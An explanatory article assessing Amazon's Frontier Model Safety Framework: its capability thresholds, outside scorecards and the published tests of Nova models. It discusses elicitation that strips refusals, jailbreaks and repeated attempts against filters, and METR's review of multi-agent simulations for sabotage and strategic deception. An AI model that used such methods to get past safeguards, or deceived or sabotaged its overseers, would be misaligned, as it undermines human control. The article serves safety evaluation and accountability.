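# External assessments and criticisms of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

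## The framework, its assessors and their overall marks

Amazon builds the Nova family of AI models, and in February 2025 it published a policy for the most capable of them, the Frontier Model Safety Framework. In such a policy, a company that develops frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of the day) states which dangerous abilities it will test them for and what it will do if it finds one. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. The companies write these policies themselves and mostly judge their own compliance, so outside groups have begun comparing the policies and, in a few cases, marking them.

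### What Amazon undertook to do

Amazon's policy fulfils a pledge from the year before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary pledges, including one to publish a safety framework about severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the text, lists Amazon among the organisations.

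Amazon's framework identifies three such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research itself. For each, Amazon sets a single Critical Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will not release a model to the public without added safeguards. Before any release, Amazon runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limit of what the model can do in a dangerous domain. The methods include automated benchmarks, red teaming (testers try to make the model do harm or to get around its protections) and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as internet search.

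If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds protections against misuse and theft of the model, then runs a safeguards evaluation to check whether they are adequate. If they are not, Amazon delays the model's release. The testing team tells the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel that the model has reached the threshold. Senior leadership approves the safeguards and makes the final decision on whether to release the model. Amazon also commits to publishing information about its safety evaluations whenever it launches a frontier model.

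Amazon calls the framework "a living document" and promises to revisit it at least once a year, but appears not to have revised it so far. Its report of 4 November 2025 to the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary disclosure scheme for AI developers, still linked to the February 2025 file. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a test report from January, shows that Amazon was still using the policy eleven months after publishing it. By then OpenAI was on the second version of its own policy and Google DeepMind on the third. Amazon's first yearly review was due in February 2026. The company may have held it and changed nothing, since it promised to update the text only "as necessary" and did not promise to announce the outcome.

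Amazon has not revised the framework, so the assessors have all been reading the same text. METR (2025) linked to the February file in the March 2025 edition of its comparison of company policies, and its December edition lists Amazon's policy with no version number. SaferAI, whose marks are given below, seems to have had no other version to score.

### Who has assessed it, and who has not

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve published policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the timing of tests, and accountability. It quotes the relevant passages side by side and records whether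 each element is present, but gives no marks.

In the December 2025 edition, Amazon's policy has eight of the nine elements. It lacks conditions for halting the development of a model, as distinct from its release. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine, while Cohere has four. The count records only whether an element is present, whether the company gives it a sentence or a chapter, so it isn't a grade. All twelve policies, for example, count as having accountability arrangements.

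Amazon also thanks METR in the framework for feedback during drafting. METR discloses that it has partnered with five developers, including Amazon, to pilot risk assessments, and that these companies have given it access to their models and free tokens (credit for running them). It takes no money from AI companies and accepts no donations from frontier developers' employees. Amazon does not explain what METR suggested or which suggestions it took, so the thanks are poor evidence that METR approved of the result. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's register of the published texts, states explicitly that a listing is not an endorsement.

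METR's intellectual dependence seems to matter more. It proposed this style of policy, writes example drafts and offers to help companies that want one. It is therefore a reliable guide to what the policies contain, but less clearly a good judge of whether the approach works. METR gives Amazon no mark, however, so the relationship can't have inflated one.

Two well-known scorecards of AI companies leave Amazon out. One is AI Lab Watch, a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman tracks what developers do about safety, under headings such as sharing information on risks and planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive early. The scorecard in Stein-Perlman (2025) covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, so Amazon's framework has no grade. A future grade seems unlikely, since the site's last update, as of July 2026, was on 15 September 2025. In *New scorecard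 evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the site's redesign, Stein-Perlman wrote of the percentages that "I don't feel great about the numbers" and said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

The other scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which convenes a panel of experts to grade companies from A to F. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies in December 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine in July 2026. Amazon is in neither. For 2026, the institute says it wanted mainly the companies with the most capable models, and it chose them by their standing on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, continued investment in frontier systems and regional spread. Amazon's omission is therefore not a judgment of its safety policy. But the index covers conduct as well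 as promises, including tests run, incidents and whistleblower protection, so readers cannot use it to compare Amazon with its rivals on these points.

### SaferAI's 18%

The only current overall mark comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve policies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so SaferAI is marking companies against a standard it helped to write.

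The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how it models the path from a capability to a harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and whether it has turned that limit into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and how the company checks that they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who oversees the people who make them, and what the public learns.

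Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for example, the scorers look for a clear statement of the most risk the company will accept in each domain. The company can state this as a quantity, such as economic damage for cyberattacks or number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario. A criterion the company never mentions gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement 10%, a partial treatment 25% and a moderate treatment with important gaps 50%. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". The scorers then take weighted averages within each dimension and give the four dimensions equal weight.

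In the latest version of the paper Amazon gets 18%.

| Dimension | Amazon | Median of 12 companies | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 11% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 16% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 22% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

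Amazon's overall score of 18% is the average of its four scores (11%, 16%, 23% and 22%). Cohere has the lowest overall score, at 8%. Amazon and Microsoft, both on 18%, hold the two middle places among the twelve companies, so the median is also 18%. Amazon ranks ninth on risk identification, five points below the median, but sixth on treatment and governance, where it is slightly above the median.

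Stelling and colleagues define the peer ceiling as the score a company would get if it copied, for each criterion, the best provision written by any of the twelve companies. That score is 51%, and Amazon's 18% is 33 points below it. With the four categories weighted equally, governance accounts for about 13 of those points, identification for 9, treatment for 8 and analysis for 3. If Amazon matched the best existing governance provisions and changed nothing else, its overall mark would rise to about 31%, close behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Those changes concern who decides and who checks, so they need no advance in the science of testing models. Copying would help less with risk analysis. The ceiling there is only 28%, which suggests that no company in the industry yet has strong provisions for it.

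SaferAI has published marks more than once. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a July 2025 release that also used 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update of SaferAI's online ratings to July 2026, so Amazon's current mark may differ from the paper's 18%.

### How much weight the mark can bear

Stelling and colleagues scored only the framework. They gave no credit for model cards (the technical documents that companies publish alongside a model), research papers or unpublished internal practice. An earlier SaferAI exercise, in 2024, covered every public document, but the team dropped that approach for reasons that seem sound. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a model card records what a company did once. Large companies also publish more, so counting everything would favour them. Under this rule, Amazon cannot get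 credit for a report like *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which gives biology benchmark scores for three of its models.

A score can also overstate what a company does, because companies earn marks even for promises they break. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Amazon's 18% is therefore a mark for its written commitments. Amazon may do much more than it has committed to, or less, and outsiders cannot tell which without an independent audit.

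The scorers also give credit for commitments that are present and detailed, even if they are poorly designed. In their example, a company that defines its capability thresholds clearly would score well on that criterion even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Much of the substantive criticism of Amazon's framework concerns where its thresholds are set, which the percentage score largely does not measure.

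The scores also depend on judgement. One researcher made the first pass on three of the dimensions and another on governance, and two more reviewed every score for consistency across companies. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. But the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is imprecise. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which they don't, raising one from 25% to 50% would lift the overall mark by about 0.4 of a point. Five such changes would close the two-point gap between Amazon and either Google DeepMind above it (20%) or xAI and NVIDIA below it (both 16%). Closing the 16-point gap to Anthropic would take more than forty. Amazon's place in the middle of the field therefore looks secure, but its exact rank there means very little.

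Rankings also depend on what is measured. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's text has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also assesses conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Amazon could move as far in either direction on a scorecard like AI Lab Watch's, but no one has assessed it that way.

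SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. For Amazon, this is relevant only to the ranking and perhaps to the peer ceiling, if some of the best provisions are G42's.

The benchmark is the most contestable choice. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI companies may not be able to do the same, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, and that regulators and investors may reasonably expect the same assurance from them as from other dangerous industries. Even if they are right, 18 out of 100 could still be a misleading description of Amazon's policy, since its best competitor scores 34.

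The peer ceiling of 51% is a fairer yardstick. Amazon reaches about a third of it and Anthropic two-thirds. Even this comparison slightly overstates the critics' case. Each provision behind the 51% appears in some company's policy, but no company has adopted them all, and the figure doesn't account for the burden of doing so.

Percentages from different reviews are not on the same scale. In 2023, a rapid review by researchers writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave an earlier Amazon safety policy 58%. The reviewers praised the physical security of Amazon's data centres but deducted marks because the policy included little about sharing information. That review scored a different document against a different checklist, so the drop from 58% to 18% is not evidence that Amazon's policy got worse.

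## The capability thresholds and the risks left out

Amazon's framework requires added safeguards only for models that reach a Critical Capability Threshold, so a threshold that is set too high, or is too vague to apply, would weaken the safeguards that depend on it.

### What the three thresholds require

A model reaches Amazon's weapons threshold only if it can act as an interactive, "expert-level" instructor and gives people "material uplift" over the research and tools already open to the public. The uplift must be enough for someone who isn't an expert in the subject "to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". A model that explains the chemistry well but can't get a novice through production doesn't meet the threshold.

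The cyber threshold also depends on material uplift, which must enable a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks, to discover new, high-value software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

A model reaches the threshold for AI research when it can do the whole job of developing and deploying frontier models without human researchers, and those new models would themselves pose severe risk. Amazon's examples of that risk are faster development of CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods. Amazon doesn't mention uplift in its definition of this threshold.

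Comparing the policies that METR quotes side by side shows how high these thresholds are. OpenAI's policy is a useful comparison because it has two levels in each of the same domains.

| Domain | Amazon's only threshold | OpenAI's "High" level | OpenAI's "Critical" level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert can reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | A novice with basic technical training gets meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the engineering or synthesis without people |
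| Cyber | A moderately skilled person can find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | The model automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new attack strategies |
| AI research | The model fully automates work on dangerous frontier models | The model is worth a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | The model fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

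Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyber are close to OpenAI's lower level, though the words "reliably" and "deploy" make the weapons threshold somewhat harder to reach. Its threshold for AI research is at OpenAI's upper level. Anthropic and Microsoft also have earlier levels for AI research. Anthropic's first level is a model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and Microsoft's "High" level includes a model that can complete several days' worth of general work by itself. A model could do most of Amazon's research and greatly speed it up without reaching Amazon's threshold.

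In its weapons threshold, Amazon mentions only help to non-experts. Anthropic has a second level for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and Meta and Microsoft both cover help to experts working on new agents. A model that was useful to trained virologists but too difficult for anyone else to use could stay below Amazon's threshold, however dangerous it was.

In other respects, Amazon's framework covers more than those of some rivals. The Anthropic policy in METR's comparison included a promise to investigate cyber threats but no threshold for them, and Meta's framework has no threshold for AI research.

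Stelling and colleagues give Amazon 25% for defining its thresholds in words. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta get the highest score, 50%, partly because they have several levels. Stelling and colleagues complain that Amazon doesn't explain why it chose this level as the unacceptable one or why it has only one. With an earlier level, the company would know when to start preparing safeguards, and with a later one, it would know when the first set was no longer enough. With only one level, the same rule applies to a model just past the threshold and to one far beyond it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, calls for signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. The complaint is strongest for AI research, where the single threshold comes so late, and weaker for weapons and cyber, where Amazon's only level is about the same as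 OpenAI's first.

Stelling and colleagues make two mistakes in explaining this mark. They call the thresholds "grounded in risk modelling", yet elsewhere they find no description of risk modelling in the framework and give Amazon 10% for it. The second finding is correct, because Amazon promises to work with governments, experts and other companies on threat modelling but doesn't publish an account of how a capability could lead to harm. They also misquote the weapons threshold as enabling "a subject matter expert", which reverses its meaning. Neither mistake affects the total much, since cutting the mark from 25% to 10% would lower Amazon's overall score by about a third of a point.

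### How much uplift is "material"?

Amazon never says how much uplift would count as material, though it notes in a footnote that uplift "can be quantitatively assessed" in controlled trials.

In a hypothetical test, two groups of non-experts attempt a laboratory task that stands in for part of making a weapon. The success rate is 10% in the group with ordinary internet access and 25% in the group that also has the model. Would this result mean the model has reached the threshold?

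One tester could conclude that the model meets Amazon's threshold because it multiplied the success rate by two and a half, while another could conclude that it doesn't, because three quarters of the people with the model still failed and the threshold requires that a non-expert can succeed "reliably". Both readings fit Amazon's wording. A third tester might point out that the task was only part of the process, and Amazon doesn't say how success at a part counts towards the whole.

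The size of the study also matters. With 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 8 to 22. If Amazon had defined material uplift as 20 points, the central estimate of 15 would be below the threshold in both studies, but the top of the interval would be above it. A usable threshold therefore needs both a number and a rule for handling uncertainty, and Amazon gives neither.

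Amazon also doesn't say whether a rival's AI model counts as one of the publicly available tools against which it measures uplift. If it does, and people using the rival's model succeed 23% of the time, the uplift from Amazon's model shrinks to two points, even though the model is just as capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon belongs, calls the resulting danger "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Each new model adds little to what is already available, so none crosses a threshold, while the total risk keeps growing.

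A fixed baseline avoids this problem. When OpenAI assesses how much a model helps with biological and chemical threats, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. But both companies reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so they had only partly solved the problem.

Stelling and colleagues also give Amazon 25% for quantitative thresholds, the highest score any company gets, which it shares only with Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic. The scoring rules allow some credit for a threshold that a company could measure, even if it hasn't chosen the number, and Amazon got this credit for its footnote on uplift studies. The score seems generous, because the footnote doesn't help measure the AI research threshold, which doesn't involve uplift, and Microsoft gets only 10% for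 a policy that relies on the similar phrase "meaningful uplift".

### The missing limit on risk

A company could work out what counts as material if it first decided how much risk it would accept, but Amazon states no risk tolerance. The closest it comes is saying that its thresholds describe capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", without specifying how many deaths, how much damage or what probability.

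The invented study illustrates how a risk tolerance would help decide whether uplift is material. Suppose that analysts put the chance of a serious attempt at a biological attack at 1% a year, and that real attackers would succeed as often as the people in the study. The yearly chance of a successful attack would then rise from 0.1% to 0.25%, an increase of 0.15 percentage points. That uplift would be material if Amazon had said it would accept an added risk of no more than 0.1 points a year, but not if its limit were 0.2 points.

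Stelling and colleagues give Amazon 7% for setting a risk tolerance. They give 25% for a qualitative tolerance, which they infer from Amazon's thresholds, and 0% on each of two criteria that require numbers. These three scores average about 8%, and a zero for the process of choosing a tolerance lowers the result to 7%. Anthropic, G42 and Microsoft get the same score, which is the median, and Meta gets the highest, at 22%. No company states its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability.

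The Frontier Model Forum defends this approach by arguing that the science is immature. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from records of how often components have failed. Frontier AI developers have no such records, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers they use often come from consulting experts. The forum expects companies to revise their thresholds and lists of risks as understanding improves. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft similarly argues that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts".

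This is a convincing reply to the demand for probabilities. The calculation above depends on a 1% chance of an attempt, a figure nobody can estimate with much confidence. A precise number can also measure the wrong thing. For biology and chemistry, xAI requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which measures how often the model refuses but gives little indication of what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Amazon is also not unusual in lacking figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks which still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

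But immature science doesn't explain why Amazon leaves out the size of the harm, since it could adopt any of several published figures without new research. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tens of billions of dollars as the scale of economic damage that these frameworks are meant to address.

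Amazon could also publish a provisional figure for material uplift and change it later. The argument for flexible thresholds depends on companies revising them, which Amazon appears not to have done. Without even a provisional figure, Amazon will decide what "material" means after it has seen the results, when the model is finished and ready for release.

### The risks with no threshold

Amazon's three domains are the ones METR finds most often in the published policies. They also set the scope of Amazon's tests of Nova Premier, reported in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). The main omissions are persuasion, meaning the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. Google DeepMind addresses both, though it calls its thresholds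 for them exploratory or illustrative. Naver and xAI cover loss of control, and NVIDIA lists persuasion.

Loss of control is the more serious omission because it results from how Amazon defines its thresholds. Amazon describes critical capabilities as those that could cause significant harm "if misused". This assumes a malicious user, so the definition would exclude a model that caused harm without one. The AI research threshold overlaps with this risk, since AI systems that improve other AI systems are one route to losing control. But Amazon's stated concern there is that automated research would produce models with more dangerous weapons and cyber abilities.

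The Frontier Model Forum offers little support for leaving it out. It names three domains on which companies are reaching consensus: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions.

Omitting persuasion is easier to defend. The forum considers these frameworks most useful for risks that are severe, credible, greater than those from existing tools, and either sudden or irreversible. A company could argue that mass manipulation would build up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Amazon gives no reason for omitting either risk.

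Stelling and colleagues give Amazon's framework 0% for justifying its exclusions, which is slightly harsh. Amazon says that the framework is for severe risks "unique to frontier AI models" that need specialised tests and safeguards, and that its wider responsible AI programme deals with others. Meta gets 10% for listing criteria for inclusion without applying them to the risks it leaves out, and Amazon's statement does much the same in less detail. The criticism is still fair, because a better answer would take little more. OpenAI, for example, lists five capabilities for which it has not set thresholds, including evading safeguards and replicating autonomously, and explains why they need more research or monitoring first.

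The explanation for Amazon's 25% score for coverage of known risks contains an error. Stelling and colleagues list nuclear and radiological risks among those Amazon omits, just after noting that it covers CBRN weapons, which include both. They use similar wording about Meta, which does omit them, so the phrase may have been carried over. It is unclear whether the error lowered Amazon's score. Anthropic gets 50% with thresholds for only CBRN weapons and AI research, which suggests that Amazon deserved at least as much. But Microsoft covers roughly the same risks as Amazon and also gets 25%. A score of 50% would raise Amazon's score for risk identification from 11% to 16%, about the median, and its overall score from 18% to 19%.

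Amazon scores 10% on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, the highest mark any company gets. It earned this by saying that its internal and external red teamers surface "early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Amazon doesn't say who looks for new kinds of danger, how often, or how a discovery would lead to a new threshold. Meta has the beginnings of such a process. It holds periodic workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and then designs tests for any it finds. Stelling and colleagues credit this mainly under monitoring after release.

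## Testing, safeguards and security

A threshold is useful only if Amazon's tests can detect when a model has reached it and the safeguards it triggers are strong enough. Stelling and colleagues find gaps in both the tests and the safeguards, though the scores they give range from 0% to 74%.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model that refuses a tester's request for help with a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge, and an attacker who gets around the refusal will find it. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. They may train the model not to refuse, give it tools, or write better prompts.

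Amazon promises that its maximal capability evaluation will find the "outer bounds" of a model's dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't name the elicitation techniques it will use. Stelling and colleagues give the framework 25% for elicitation because Amazon doesn't commit to having its testers match what real attackers could do.

METR's comparison supports the criticism. METR counts Amazon among the seven companies with a commitment on elicitation, but the passage it quotes from Amazon contains little more than that statement of aim. Amazon's wording doesn't specify how much effort a "maximal" evaluation requires, so an afternoon of prompting or a month of retraining could qualify. Anthropic commits to testing models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, because it assumes attackers may defeat the refusals or steal the weights. OpenAI tests a version of the model that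 almost never refuses, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. Microsoft promises to scale its efforts to the resources of the attackers it has in mind.

Amazon accepts that one test will seldom be enough, and it promises a range of benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. It doesn't say which of these it will run in each domain, or what it would do if their results conflicted, for example if a model did very well on a biology benchmark but red teamers found it of little practical use.

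### When Amazon tests

Amazon says it tests models during training, before release, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. Stelling and colleagues give Amazon 0% for testing frequency because it sets no fixed schedule. According to METR's comparison, several other companies do. Microsoft reassesses its models at least every six months. Naver aims for every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic reassesses after a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation.

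Amazon promises to test every frontier model before public release, so a zero seems harsh. But the missing schedule matters more after release, when a model can become more capable without any change by its developer. Users discover better prompts, connect the model to new tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Only Amazon's own updates trigger a new test, so the framework doesn't require one when users make a model more capable.

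Stelling and colleagues also give Amazon 0% for allowing for such improvements, and here the mark is fair. Microsoft runs its six-monthly assessments partly to catch them. Amazon doesn't promise to do the same, or to leave a safety margin by acting while a model is still some way below a threshold.

### Safeguards against misuse

Amazon promises two kinds of protection once a model reaches a threshold. The protections against misuse, which SaferAI calls deployment measures, include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to behave safely, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Amazon also says it makes models resistant to malicious fine-tuning and has procedures for responding to incidents.

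Stelling and colleagues give these measures a score of 25%. Their main complaint is that Amazon doesn't tie the measures to any threshold, and Amazon's description of the list as "examples of current safety mitigations" supports this. Amazon already uses these protections on models below the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what it would add for a model above one. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, sets a standard of required safeguards for each threshold.

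Amazon then runs its safeguards evaluation. Amazon doesn't define a pass mark, but it gives an example of how the safeguards might work, which is by "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". It doesn't specify how skilled the attackers are, how long they have, or how often they may succeed.

If red teamers get a dangerous answer past a filter on one attempt in 50, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 200 times has a 98% chance. Whether the filter prevents "reliable" elicitation depends on how many attempts Amazon assumes, and on whether it would notice and block someone making them.

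A filter can also pass its evaluation and then fail against an attack that someone invents later. Stelling and colleagues give Amazon 0% for monitoring its safeguards after release. This looks too low by their own scale, which gives 10% for a bare acknowledgement. Amazon promises to fix jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's protections) when people report them, pays outsiders to find security flaws, and has teams building ways to track how attackers try to defeat its security. But it doesn't promise to repeat the safeguards evaluation on a model already in use, which is the substance of the complaint.

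### The 74% for security

Amazon's best result is for containment measures, the other kind of protection. Stelling and colleagues give it 74%, the highest mark of the twelve companies. The mark is weighted 60% for detail and 40% for proof that the measures are sufficient. Amazon gets 90% for detail and 50% for proof, so the total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

The framework includes a detailed appendix on security, which takes up three of its eight pages. Amazon encrypts model data, and engineers need a hardware security token and membership of an approved group to access it. Two people must approve every code change. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no human operator can access them, and outside security reviewers have checked that design.

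But the appendix describes Amazon's existing security for the whole company and its cloud business. Amazon calls these controls "the baseline for more advanced security approaches", which it is still designing for models at or beyond its thresholds and which the appendix doesn't describe. For a model past a threshold, the appendix has the same defect as the list of deployment measures, yet Stelling and colleagues gave the appendix 74% for detail and the list 25%. If they had given the appendix 25% too, Amazon's containment mark would have been 35%.

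The evidence that the measures are sufficient is also limited. A review of Nitro's design can show that Amazon's own operators are locked out of the servers, but not that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal a model by recruiting an employee with legitimate access. Amazon also doesn't specify which attackers its security is meant to withstand. The 74% is good evidence that Amazon has described serious cloud security, but weak evidence that it has a plan for protecting a dangerous model.

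### The evaluation of Nova Premier

In July 2025, Krishna and colleagues at Amazon gave the first detailed public account of the procedure when they reported their tests of Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model. Their benchmark results are easiest to interpret alongside those for the older Nova Pro and the newer Nova 2.0 Lite.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
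| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Longer written answers on laboratory procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
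| Hacking challenges with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. Amazon published the models' scores only in January 2026. They suggest that by 2025 the models had some of the "expert-level" knowledge described in Amazon's weapons threshold. The test involves no laboratory work, however, so the scores don't mean that a novice with either model could make a weapon.

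To examine biology more closely, Amazon hired the consultancy Nemesys Insights, which asked Nova Premier 120 questions and had three experts score each answer. The model refused 17% outright, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions the model definitely should not answer. They rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to reach the threshold for biological threats, and described its own analysis as limited and exploratory.

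This exercise was narrower than the framework envisages. All 120 questions were about biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods, which Amazon defines as comparisons of people working with and without the model, but Nemesys graded the model's answers and made no such comparison. The model refused or deflected about a third of the questions, and the experts learned little from those responses about what it knew.

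In the cyber domain, Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the 40 hacking challenges. Amazon's own security staff also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would evade detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. Krishna and colleagues give no figures for this work but report that the model had "capable guardrails", because it declined or its filters intervened when the requests became more advanced.

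That finding concerns the safeguards, whereas a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure the model's abilities. In one hacking challenge, the filters blocked Nova Premier just before it produced a working exploit. In others, it stopped before finishing an attack, and Krishna and colleagues think this was probably due to its safety training and not to "a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the low scores partly reflect that training, and someone who undid it might get better results.

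METR raised a similar concern about the tests of automated AI research. It reviewed records of Nova Premier's attempts at six machine-learning tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. It also examined simulations in which several copies of the model worked together under pressure to misbehave. Amazon's automated judges had flagged behaviour in 56% of these scenarios, up from 33% for Nova Pro, but the company's reviewers decided that none of it crossed a threshold. METR found no sign of sabotage or strategic deception, but filters had been running during the simulations, and it recommended repeating some with the safeguards off. It concluded that Nova Premier had not reached the threshold and that modest extra elicitation was unlikely to change this.

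Krishna and colleagues conclude that Nova Premier is "safe for public release" and add that external reviewers agree. However, the reviewers' reported findings are narrower, with METR's covering only AI research and Nemesys's only biology. Krishna and colleagues mention no outside tester for cyber operations.

They also don't say what result would have crossed any of the thresholds. This hardly matters for AI research, because a model that can't complete set tasks is plainly far from automating the whole field. A model that solves one hacking challenge in 40 without help is probably also well short of the cyber threshold, even allowing for the filters. It matters more for biology, because Nova Premier already had a capability that Nemesys considered necessary for reaching the threshold, and Amazon hasn't published what else a model would need.

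### Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next public evaluation, published in January 2026, was better in some respects. It covered one model in Nova 2, a family of four according to Amazon's technical report. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had issued a service card for the release current on 2 December 2025, so the model had been out for some weeks before the evaluation appeared.

This time Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. Amazon's paper *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* reports that the study found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, because the model improved the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans. Nemesys still placed the model below the "overall CBRN threshold". In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics.

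To Amazon's credit, it acted on a problem its testing found and disclosed it, although no threshold had been crossed. But the researchers don't publish the size of the uplift, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came to the threshold. Better planning may well not enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and that could justify the verdict. The word "overall" is harder to justify, because under the framework's wording, help with any one type of CBRN weapon would be enough to cross the threshold. The researchers also report no test of whether the new filters worked.

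The study may also have underestimated the model's abilities. The researchers write that the results for the other three weapon types confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which implies that participants used the model with its protections on. If so, the study measured the product as Amazon sells it, not everything the model could do.

Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 hacking challenges without guidance, compared with one for Nova Premier. The researchers call this a 7.5% improvement, but it is a rise of 7.5 percentage points, or a fourfold increase. Most of the gains came on easy challenges. In more realistic tests on the Hack The Box training platform, the researchers found no material uplift for moderately skilled attackers.

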